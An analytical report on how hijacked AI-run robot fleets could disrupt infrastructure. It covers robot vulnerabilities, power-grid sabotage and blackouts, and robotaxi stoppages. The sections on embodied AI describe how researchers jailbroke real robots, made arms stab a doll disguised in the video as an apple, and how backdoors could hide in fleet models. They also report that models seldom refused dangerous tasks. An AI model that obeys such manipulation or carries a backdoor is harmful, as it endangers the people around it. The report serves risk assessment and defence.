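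The 79% covers more than robots, and only 255 records are specific to them. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws, or 65%, over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may also have been fixed, because a maker may have repaired a flaw without announcing it, or announced a repair that nobody has checked, as happened with the G1. Still, poor record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap, which probably reflects how much slower it is to repair machines in the field than software on a server.

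The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws, or 32%, could seriously affect physical safety. The group stresses that this rating is its own analysis, and the rating does not mean that anyone has been hurt. A disclosed flaw is a mistake that somebody found and reported, usually a researcher who wanted the maker to fix it. An attack also requires an intruder with a motive, a robot that still has the flaw, and a way to reach that robot. Counts of flaws also depend heavily on how hard people look. A popular robot that many researchers take apart will have more recorded flaws than an obscure one that is easier to hijack, and a flaw that a criminal or a state has kept secret will not appear at all.

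### Changing what the AI decides

An intruder may be able to control a robot without breaking into its computer. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) that a conventional robot accepts a narrow range of orders. A robot with general AI may also take into account a sign on a wall, a web page, a note in its memory or a message from another robot. False information in any of these could lead it to a bad decision, which its motors would then carry out correctly.

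Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the point at which the intruder first gains influence, rather than by the resulting damage. Knowing that point helps engineers choose the right repair. If a robot drives into a door because an intruder altered its camera images, patching its motor controller will not help. A false entry in a robot's long-term memory may affect its behaviour for weeks after the intruder loses access.

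Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI* that every new ability gives attackers another way in. A face-recognition gate can be attacked mainly through its camera, while a robot that plans, handles objects, remembers and uses software tools can be attacked through each of those abilities. General AI therefore makes a robot fleet easier to mislead, and would also make it more dangerous if hijacked. However, much of the evidence comes from digital experiments rather than real-world tests. Of the 29 attacks on machine vision that Li and colleagues tabulate, 15 altered the images digitally instead of changing anything in front of a camera, and the table lists real-world data for only four.

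Researchers have talked real robots out of their safety rules, including a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, according to *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers. In September 2026, the safety group Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robotics foundation model MolmoAct2 control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked each model to do five dangerous tasks. The group recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026).

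Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve spread its trials evenly, each model tried each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time. All the other combinations of model and task then produced two refusals in 280 trials, or fewer than one in a hundred. An intruder with access to an ordinary user's account might therefore be able to get a robot to attempt such tasks just by asking, although the robots may have failed in some of the 278 trials where they didn't refuse.

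Whether an AI refuses also depends on how it identifies the object in front of it. The Urdu newspaper Roznama Dunya reported that when Robocurve's researchers told robots to stab a child's doll, the models usually refused. When the researchers altered the video so that the doll appeared to be an apple, the robot arms stabbed it in all 12 trials. No safety rule had failed in the ordinary sense, because cutting an apple is harmless. In October, *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported another laboratory test, presented at the robotics conference IROS, in which a hacked robot stabbed a stand-in for a human hand.

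A fleet would be more exposed to tampering with the model itself. Gong and colleagues describe backdoors, hidden changes that leave a model working normally until it meets a particular trigger. An operator could test such a robot for months and find nothing wrong. Because makers copy one model to many machines, every robot in the fleet would have the same backdoor, and comparing the robots would not reveal it. Gong and colleagues also cite research on tampered packages of common robot software, which could bring the same problem to machines from several makers.

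### Which defences have worked

Ordinary account security is the defence that has most clearly worked on real robots. Unitree's ownership check stopped Laflamme's demonstrated attack from working, and tokay0 recorded the Shark flaw as fixed. AI models' ability to refuse harmful orders has also been properly tested on real robots, and it performed badly. Both findings come from only a few products, but they suggest that operators should trust controls on who may give orders more than an AI's judgement of those orders.

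Researchers have proposed many other defences. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026, but 50 of the attacks and only 36 of the defences directly concern robots run by large AI models. Most of the remaining defences come from related research, such as work on self-driving cars, and may not transfer well to robots with hands.

Defences are concentrated at the last stage, where a separate program checks each action just before or while the robot performs it. These checks can work however the intruder got in. A speed limit, for example, can protect a person nearby whether a hacker, a confused AI or a bug is making the robot move too fast. But it cannot distinguish permitted movements that serve the owner from those that serve an intruder. A program that tried to judge a movement's purpose would need more time, and Liu and colleagues point out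 that very little is available while a robot is moving.

They also argue that a high detection rate doesn't prove that a defence works. Suppose a checker catches 95% of malicious plans and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. If each robot makes 1,000 plans a day, a fleet of 2,000 would make 20,000 unnecessary stops a day, and its operator would soon be tempted to turn the checker off. If all 2,000 robots used the same checker and received the same malicious plan in similar surroundings, the checker would probably stop nearly all of them or almost none, so the 5% miss rate doesn't mean that only one robot in 20 would obey the intruder.

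Liu and colleagues found much less research on memory, on the software and networks that connect a robot's parts, and on whether robots should trust each other's messages. An attack on a fleet would be likely to start or spread through those networks or through trust between robots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of papers on a topic measures how much attention researchers give it, not how dangerous it is. Companies can also borrow a good deal of network security from other industries. But a defence that protects one robot arm in a laboratory has not yet been tested on a fleet.

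### From two robots to a fleet at work

None of these researchers took control of a large fleet. Laflamme's attack passed between two humanoids, and tokay0 used one of his vacuums to command another. The numbers are small partly because it would be unethical and illegal for a researcher to seize thousands of strangers' robots. The tests are therefore weak evidence of the most robots a criminal could take over.

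Sending one brief command to a whole fleet looks much easier for an intruder than co-ordinating the robots for hours. At any moment some robots are charging, out of radio range or switched off, and others run older software. Thousands of machines suddenly changing their behaviour would also attract attention, and the maker could use the shared cloud service to cut the intruder off, unless the intruder had locked the maker out first.

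There is even less evidence that a hijacked robot could disrupt an infrastructure site. The robots in these tests stabbed dolls or poured water on a toaster, in rooms that researchers had arranged. No hijacked robot in these studies made its way through a working power station or port and interrupted service. To do that, a robot would have to cope with unfamiliar equipment, closed doors and staff who might switch it off, and its AI would need to understand the site well enough to choose actions that would cause disruption.

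Stopping a robot requires none of that skill. The flaws in the Vision 60 already included access to its emergency stop, and a faulty update could stop a fleet without any intruder. The harm would depend on the work the robots had been doing. A site would lose only its patrols if that was all it used them for, but it could lose the service it provides if it had come to depend on them to move goods or make repairs.

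## Electric power

Saboteurs have attacked power networks for decades without robots. Most of the attacks cut off no customers, a few left a district without power for days, and hardly any affected a whole country. The worst European blackout in more than 20 years was not caused by an attack. Robots would matter only if they changed the attacks that people already carry out, most likely by letting an attacker reach more places at the same time.

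### From the power station to the socket

Power stations, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity, and transformers raise its voltage for transmission. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to deliver the same power and loses only a hundredth as much energy as heat. Transmission lines carry the power across the country to substations, which are fenced yards of transformers and switches that lower the voltage again. Distribution lines then carry it to streets and buildings.

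A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so operators have to keep generation equal to consumption from one second to the next. They also have to keep the voltage within limits everywhere. If a line carries too much current, or the voltage at a generator goes too high or too low, automatic protection disconnects that equipment before it burns out, but the rest of the grid then has to operate without it.

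### Planning to lose one part

Operators expect parts to fail and keep capacity in reserve. The Berlin Senate's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026), a written answer to a member of the city's parliament, explains that they follow the n-1 rule, under which other parts must be able to take over if any single line or transformer fails, so that the supply is not interrupted.

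Suppose three lines feed a city that uses 180 megawatts, and each line can carry 100. Normally each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and nobody notices. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry all 180, so its protection disconnects it and the city goes dark, even though that line was undamaged. In general, *n* identical lines of capacity *c* can meet a demand *L* after losing *k* of their number only if

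*L* / (*n* − *k*) ≤ *c*.

When power in a large network loses its usual route, it also flows through neighbouring regions, where it can overload more lines in a cascade.

The n-1 rule covers only one failure because two at once are rare when failures are independent. If each of the three lines breaks down once in five years and takes a day to repair, two will be out together only about once in 1,500 years. Few cities would pay for a fourth line at those odds. Storms make double failures more common than this, and a saboteur who reaches two lines in one night can cause one deliberately. The rule therefore protects well against independent failures but much less against failures with a common cause.

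Even so, a few simultaneous losses don't necessarily black out a whole country. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), Martin Braun, head of the German energy research institute Fraunhofer IEE, says deliberate attacks could plausibly cause long regional outages, but a long national blackout would also require the backup and protection systems to fail. Braun says there is no fixed number of lost megawatts or substations beyond which the German grid would collapse. Whether it collapses depends on which parts fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at the time.

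Weaker grids have less margin to absorb damage. In January 2015, officials in Pakistan blamed a militant attack on a transmission line for a blackout that spread to about 80% of the country.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. An official investigation by 49 experts, led by two engineers from unaffected grids, reported in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, with no single root cause. The main factors were swings in power flow, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another. Sabotage isn't among the causes listed.

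According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), operators had calmed the swings, but the steps they took also raised the voltage, at first within permitted limits. Some generators disconnected when the voltage they were exposed to went too high. Some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it further, and more generators disconnected.

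The first loss, of 355 megawatts, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. The three losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts. Spain and Portugal had been using about 31,500, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, so losing about 6% of the supply was enough to start the collapse. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

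The automatic defences activated and cut off some customers to save the rest. This helps when there is too little power, but it couldn't stop a cascade driven by excess voltage. Staff had to switch on some of the voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and they ran out of time. No human crew or repair robot could have intervened during those 24 seconds.

Many small devices also reacted in the same way at nearly the same moment. One maker of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, reported that small household units had disconnected as the voltage rose. They did so because they had similar settings, not because anyone had hacked them. A fleet of identical robots could suffer the same kind of common-cause failure.

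Recovery was fairly quick. According to Power Peak Digest, the Portuguese transmission grid was back by 00:22 that night and the Spanish one by 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the blackout began. Operators had to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, and some of the first attempts failed. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from the EU's energy regulator, ACER, credits hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco with helping to restore supply. The cascade had mostly disconnected equipment rather than destroyed it. Recovery would probably have taken much longer if crews had also had to replace large transformers.

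### Why the equipment is hard to guard

The United States has tens of thousands of substations and hundreds of thousands of miles of transmission line. Most substations have no staff on site, and lines cross farmland, forests and rivers where fencing is impractical. Utilities can protect their most important sites well, but they can't guard every line.

German utilities and their government disagree about who should provide the protection that the grid lacks. Wehrmann (2026) reports in *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* that the municipal utilities' association VKU says preventing attacks is a job for the police and intelligence services. Another industry group, BDEW, wants the law to allow video surveillance of public spaces near infrastructure and to keep technical information about sites out of public view. The head of the energy company E.ON assumes that some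 attacks will succeed and says companies must prepare for them, according to Claims Journal's *Europe Energy Chief Warns of Growing Risk of Attacks on Infrastructure* (2026).

Large transformers are the slowest parts to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and makers usually build them to order for one site. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks, or about a year and a half to four years. A blackout can be much shorter than that, because a utility may have a spare or be able to reroute power the same day. The wait becomes dangerous when an event destroys more transformers than the spares and alternative routes can cover.

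### What attacks have done in peacetime

| Attack | Customers who lost power | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | None | 27 days of repairs, no blackout | More than $15 million |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 | Up to 4 days | Unclear |
| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 | About 60 hours | Unclear |
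| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | No total a month later |
| Several German states, September 2026 | No major outage | Brief shutdowns at power stations | Unclear |

Unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at Metcalf, a large substation. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and kept its customers supplied. The attack is famous because it might have been much worse, and it led US regulators to require physical protection for the most important substations.

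The attack in Moore County damaged two smaller substations and cut off power to most of the county. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen machine lost power, and a medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide. Police made no arrests in the first two years. The Metcalf attack damaged more equipment, but the Moore County attack did far more harm because the local network had no other way to supply its customers.

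Two attacks on Berlin's power grid caused blackouts in September 2025 and January 2026. Engineers ended the September blackout by joining two lines near the damaged section (Stromnetz Berlin, *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025). Stromnetz Berlin, the city's grid company, called the January blackout the longest in Berlin since the Second World War (*Electricity is now restored for everyone*, 2026). It affected about 100,000 people in freezing weather, and 25,500 households still had no power on the fourth day (Euronews, 2026). District heating also failed in places. A far-left group claimed responsibility, but the case was still unsolved in September 2026.

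Crews ended the January blackout with temporary connections and continued repairs afterwards. According to the Berlin Senate, the company's own specialists could have done all the work, but the company brought in contractors, some of them from Austria, and colleagues from Hamburg so that teams could repair two connections in parallel around the clock. The outside specialists were available because only Berlin needed them. If 20 cities had been attacked in the same week, they would have been in demand at home.

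Nobody knows the total cost of the January attack. A month later, the Senate could list only a few sums, such as about €200,000 of damage to building equipment at the Free University and more than €100,000 at a research centre. It had no figure for the grid repairs, and about 2,300 residents' claims for hotels and other temporary lodging were still pending. The Senate also keeps no statistics on how many businesses had to stop production. The total must therefore be far higher than the listed sums.

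The attacks of September 2026 were spread over a much wider area. Within four days, saboteurs struck in Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia, and police found explosive devices in Saxony before they went off. Wehrmann reports that power stations in the west with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts went offline for a time, but Comănescu (2026) notes in *Suspectul din spatele valului de sabotaje energetice din Germania a fost arestat* that there were no major blackouts. Police arrested a 48-year-old man, and letters claiming responsibility described the attacks as a protest against fossil fuels. When The Insider reported the arrest, investigators had not yet established whether all the incidents were connected. If one man carried out all the attacks, they show that a single person can attack several distant places without a robot, though not at the same time.

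Most incidents are much smaller. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the western United States and Canada, counted 220 physical incidents there in 2024, up from 107 in 2023 (*State of the Interconnection 2025*, 2025). Much of the rise came from one company that reported many more minor events. The count includes theft, vandalism and suspicious activity, so it depends on reporting habits as well as danger. A separate North American register ranks incidents by severity, and far fewer than 1% of those in 2024 reached its top level. Michael Ball, who runs that register, told Congress that recent physical attacks had disrupted supply, but only locally (Ball (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

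Cyberattacks have done even less damage. Ball testified that no cyberattack had ever cut power to a customer in North America, and *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that, as of March 2026, the United States had not had a large-scale breach of its grid. In July 2026, an attack that reports linked to Iran took a small British power plant offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on national supply (*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, Help Net Security, 2026).

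A more ambitious attack in Poland in December 2025 disrupted about 30 sites, including wind farms, solar farms, and plants that supply both heat and power, and left some equipment beyond repair, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). No customers lost power. The security firm Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to one Russian state group, while the UK and the EU later blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB (SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026)). The attack is the best real example of one attacker reaching many energy sites at once, but it also shows that doing so does not necessarily cause a blackout.

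### What drones have done in wartime

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones since 2022. By mid-2024, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to occupation, damage or destruction, according to the International Energy Agency, and much of the country had scheduled power cuts. Ukraine has also attacked the power supply of Russian-occupied territory. A week of drone strikes in the summer of 2026 caused blackouts across much of Crimea, and on 7 July the local supplier listed 19 towns and settlements that still had no power (Chapple, in *Crimea Goes Dark As Ukrainian Drones Target Electrical Grid*).

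These campaigns show that flying machines can damage a power system faster than crews can repair it. They are much weaker evidence about hijacked civilian robots. Each side builds or buys weapons in large numbers and chooses targets with the help of military intelligence. Each can also strike the same place again after repairs, so repair crews work under the threat of another attack. Human pilots and planners direct most of the attacks, and Russia has also used missiles with far larger warheads than small drones carry. A state at war has already accepted the risk of retaliation that restrains it in peacetime.

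Ukraine's lessons about recovery carry over to peacetime. Eurelectric (2026), which represents the European electricity industry, draws on them to recommend regular exercises, secure communications and stocks of critical equipment. These measures would help after an attack by any kind of machine or a storm.

### What a $100 billion cyberattack would require

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how AI might help someone do $100 billion of damage with such an attack. It estimates that this much damage would require about 100 million people to lose power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

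Person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they go without it, give a rough measure of the gap. For comparison, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how Russian military hackers left over 200,000 people in Ukraine without power for several hours in 2015. The table uses an assumed duration of six hours.

| Event | People affected | Longest outage | Person-hours |
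|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | About 6 hours | 1.2 million |
| Sabotage in Berlin, January 2026 | 100,000 | About 100 hours | 4 to 10 million |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 55 million | 12 to 16 hours | Up to 840 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 168 hours | 16.8 billion |

Measured in person-hours, the disruption in the scenario is 14,000 times that of the 2015 Ukrainian attack, in line with GovAI's estimate, and at least 20 times that of the Iberian blackout, which hit two countries. The Berlin saboteurs damaged only one place but caused several times more disruption than the Ukrainian attack, largely because repairing cables takes longer than turning switches back on. Person-hours are a crude measure, since the fourth day without heating is much worse than the first hour without television, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between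 the scenario and these past outages.

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade and then keeping the power from coming back. It finds no single technical obstacle to either. The constraint that would still stop an attacker who had overcome the others seems to be the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

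GovAI therefore doubts that AI companies should adopt costly safeguards aimed specifically at the $100 billion scenario. An AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them outside a conflict. GovAI thinks $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier to cause, so it may be a more useful threshold for requiring safeguards.

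### Which part of the constraint robots could relax

GovAI studied cyberattacks, so its conclusion may not apply to robots. Both kinds of attack would require co-ordinated action at many targets, though, which is hard largely because of the people involved. A hijacked fleet could replace some of the accomplices needed for a physical attack on 100 places, and general AI might replace some of the local planning. The US Energy Department's cybersecurity office has warned that AI could allow "autonomous control of devices for physical attacks", Utility Dive reported, though the office was not describing an actual case.

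Robots would do little to ease the other constraints on an attacker. The attacker would still need to understand how a particular grid was running, which even its operators can misjudge, as the Iberian blackout showed. The Polish attack reached 30 energy sites, but nobody lost power. A fleet would also have to be in the right places, and robots in homes, shops and warehouses aren't inside substations. The "diverse capabilities" that GovAI describes would also be hard to get from a fleet of thousands of identical machines.

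Robots might make more difference in keeping the power off for a week. Repair crews ended both Berlin blackouts within days because they could work safely. Robots that threatened crews could slow repairs, as drone strikes do in Ukraine. But erratic or hostile robots would quickly attract police and soldiers, and most would run out of battery within hours unless somebody recharged them.

The most likely change is therefore in the middle of the range, where robots could make it easier for a small group to cause several local blackouts at once, each similar to Moore County's or Berlin's. Ten blackouts the size of Berlin's in January would total at most 100 million person-hours, less than 1% of GovAI's scenario. That would still be the worst peacetime sabotage of a power system in any Western country, and the actual total could be higher if the ten cities had to share the same few repair specialists.

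### Robots that utilities already use

Many utilities now routinely use drones to photograph lines and towers that crews once inspected by helicopter or on foot. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has built robots that travel along live lines, inspect them and can make some small repairs. The US arm of National Grid has used a robot dog to inspect a high-voltage hall that people can't enter while the equipment is running. Utilities in China use robot arms on lifting platforms to connect and repair live distribution lines. A person usually supervises or steers these machines, which are better at inspection than repair.

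Inspection robots can make blackouts less likely by finding worn parts early, and can speed up repairs by finding damage after a storm. They also keep workers away from dangerous voltages. They do not replace the specialists who rebuilt the connections in Berlin, whose work involves heavy cable and careful hand assembly.

The same machines have insider access, and the images they collect would help an intruder learn a site's layout. Swisher (2026) argues in *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure* that the qualities that make drones useful to utilities also make them useful to attackers. She works for a company that sells drone monitoring, so she has a commercial reason to worry people, but the point is hard to dispute. The danger is limited for now because most of these robots carry little besides cameras. It would grow if utilities made large fleets strong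 enough to operate switches or handle live equipment and permitted them to do so.

### How electric power does on the five tests

No other essential service has so much unattended equipment in the open, where a drone can reach it without passing a gate. Wheeled and walking robots would find much of that terrain difficult. Utilities' own robots can get inside the fences, but there are still few of them and they can do little physical work.

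Under the n-1 rule, a well-run transmission network should have no single point of failure, and Metcalf suggests that the rule works. At lower levels of the grid, damage at one place can cut off 45,000 households. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that spreading generation and batteries across many small sites multiplies the number of targets an attacker has to disrupt. That is true for physical attacks on one site at a time, but dispersal protects less if thousands of sites use the same control software. Spain's household solar units and the Polish wind and solar farms were dispersed, yet in each case many sites were disrupted together.

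The time needed to restore power depends mainly on whether equipment is damaged. Operators restored power to two countries in 16 hours when the equipment was intact, but took 100 hours to restore it to one district of Berlin where equipment was damaged. Replacing a destroyed large transformer could take up to four years, but its customers would be without power for that long only if the utility had no spare and no other route for supplying them.

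The grid's alternative routes and reserves are a good fallback, up to the number of losses its operators have planned for. Once these run out, customers depend on their own batteries and generators. Berlin's health authority didn't have to evacuate any hospitals or care homes in January, but most households have no backup, and even large organisations may have to close, as Heathrow Airport did after a substation fire in March 2025.

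Failures can spread through a grid faster than people can react, but they don't always spread far. The Iberian cascade crossed from Spain into Portugal within seconds, then stopped near the French border, where protection systems disconnected the lines to France. A small area of south-west France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. Soon afterwards, operators used the same lines to help restore power in Spain.

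## Road, rail, air and sea transport

A transport network can stop without being damaged. When an attack or accident destroys a bridge or a length of track, the route stays shut until crews rebuild it. An intact route that is blocked, or that its operators fear is blocked, can reopen as soon as they remove the obstacle or rule out the danger. The same difference helps explain why the Iberian grid recovered faster than the grid in one district of Berlin. Blocking a route also takes much less ability than destroying it. Few machines could wreck a bridge, but any car can block a junction by stopping in it, and an airport may close because somebody thinks they have seen a drone.

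### When San Francisco's driverless taxis stopped

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights there. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in the road until they got an answer.

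The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, which is probably too high. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, but a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's count includes only stops of at least two minutes. The cars made roughly one such stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, which makes the 7,000 crossings less impressive.

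Most of the stops probably did little more than annoy other drivers, but a few delayed emergency services. SFCTA recorded at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand and at least three that hindered emergency crews. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

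During the San Francisco outage, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in the path of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8.24 p.m. the chief executive told Lurie that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear. The taxis returned to service a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

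Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, and its fleet then numbered more than 2,500, so each worker covered about 36 cars. That is enough when cars need help at random moments, but the blackout made hundreds need it in the same few hours. This was a common-cause failure, even though the cars' software mostly worked as designed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network also failed in places, which cut cars off from the remote workers. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required them to have one.

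Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout, so cars no longer need to contact a remote worker at each dark signal. This should shorten the queue for remote help, but a mistaken notice would also reach every car. Waymo told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun handling urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it could respond faster, so outsiders can't easily judge how the fleet would cope with an earthquake. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand proof that the fleet would cope with one.

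### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

In the best-known stoppage of 2026, driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped all over Wuhan. Reports began at about 9 p.m. on 31 March. More than 100 taxis stopped, some in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

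A column on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), described several rear-end crashes and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. It said the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service and then stopped where they were, as their safety rule required. That would fit what passengers saw, but neither Baidu nor the government had published a cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If the column is right, a rule that is sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street became dangerous when 100 cars stopped on fast roads in the same evening.

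Baidu's taxis stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months. By 3 August passengers could hail them again in three districts, Ifeng reported. The stoppage also hurt Baidu's competitors, because regulators stopped issuing new permits across China in April, The Straits Times reported in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators resumed only after a safety review of the whole industry. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require driverless cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection instead of relying on remote staff.

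After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of charge, and tow trucks had to remove several, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). In May the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into floodwater in Texas. In November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company suspended its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

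The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) describes how Waymo took its cars off the Bay Area's roads in advance when forecasters predicted more storms the following week. This precaution causes little disruption while nearly everyone has another way to travel. It would be far more disruptive in a city that relied on driverless vehicles to deliver food and medicine, because the operator would have to withdraw them just when people most needed supplies.

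### How many stopped cars would split a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many internet-connected cars a hack would have to stop at the same instant to break a city's road network into isolated pieces. Most of these would be ordinary cars with drivers, but the calculation is the same for driverless ones.

They began with a single road. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are too close together for another car to steer between them. The model sets that distance, *s*, at 14 metres, or twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If the cars stop at random places on a road of length *L*, the chance that a given pair is this close is

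*q* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

A road with *ℓ* lanes closes completely if a chain of such pairs reaches from one side to the other. With *ρ* stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, there are (*ρL*)^*ℓ* ways to pick one car from every lane, so the chance that at least one combination closes the road is about

*P* = 1 − [1 − *q*^(*ℓ*−1)]^((*ρL*)^*ℓ*).

On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, *q* is about 0.028 and there are 36 possible pairs, so the chance of a complete blockage is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%. Six cars per kilometre is less than 5% of what fits in a lane of bumper-to-bumper traffic. Adding a third lane with six stopped cars cuts the chance to about 15%, because three cars then have to line up. A single stopped car is enough to block a one-lane road.

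The formula treats the pairs as independent, although they are not fully so because one car belongs to several pairs. Vivek and colleagues therefore checked it against simulated traffic and recorded positions of real drivers, and it closely matched both.

They then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan, randomly marked each one open or blocked according to its probability of being blocked, and checked which junctions drivers could still travel between. Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. That density is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the cars there in medium traffic. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations dropped sharply once the network had split.

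Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling all of one such maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting Manhattan's road network, rising to more than 95% for two makers' cars. They suggested dividing cars among separate communication networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the connected cars, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the road network.

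San Francisco was far below that threshold. The city has roughly 1,900 kilometres of streets, so a third of it has about 630, or some 1,270 lane-kilometres if the average street has two lanes. If all 800 Waymo cars had stopped in that area at once, there would have been about 0.6 per lane-kilometre, a twentieth of the 13 that split Manhattan in the model. Reaching 13 would take more than 16,000 stopped cars, several times as many as Waymo recalled across the country in May. An update that disabled one large carmaker's ordinary cars would therefore threaten a city's traffic much more than any driverless taxi fleet now on the road.

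Yet 800 cars were enough to delay an ambulance, an effect the model may miss because it leaves out junctions and queues. It places cars at random along streets and ignores junctions, because a randomly placed car rarely stops in one. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions because the signals there were dark, and a car in a junction can obstruct two streets at once. The model also measures only the moment after the hack, before queues build up behind stopped cars, although Vivek and colleagues found in separate simulations that traffic slowed even when the number of stopped cars was well below the threshold. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) took this further, simulating jams that spread outwards from blocked vehicles and applying the results to Boston.

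These omissions make the model too optimistic, but others make it too pessimistic. It assumes that nobody tows a car, pushes one aside or drives over a kerb, and that no stopped car restarts by itself. In San Francisco most cars did restart, and people had to retrieve only 63. The threshold of 13 is best read as a rough guide to when a city would lose all its through routes if every stopped car stayed put. The model can't predict how long the routes would stay blocked, which is what matters to a patient in an ambulance.

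### Airports that closed for drones nobody found

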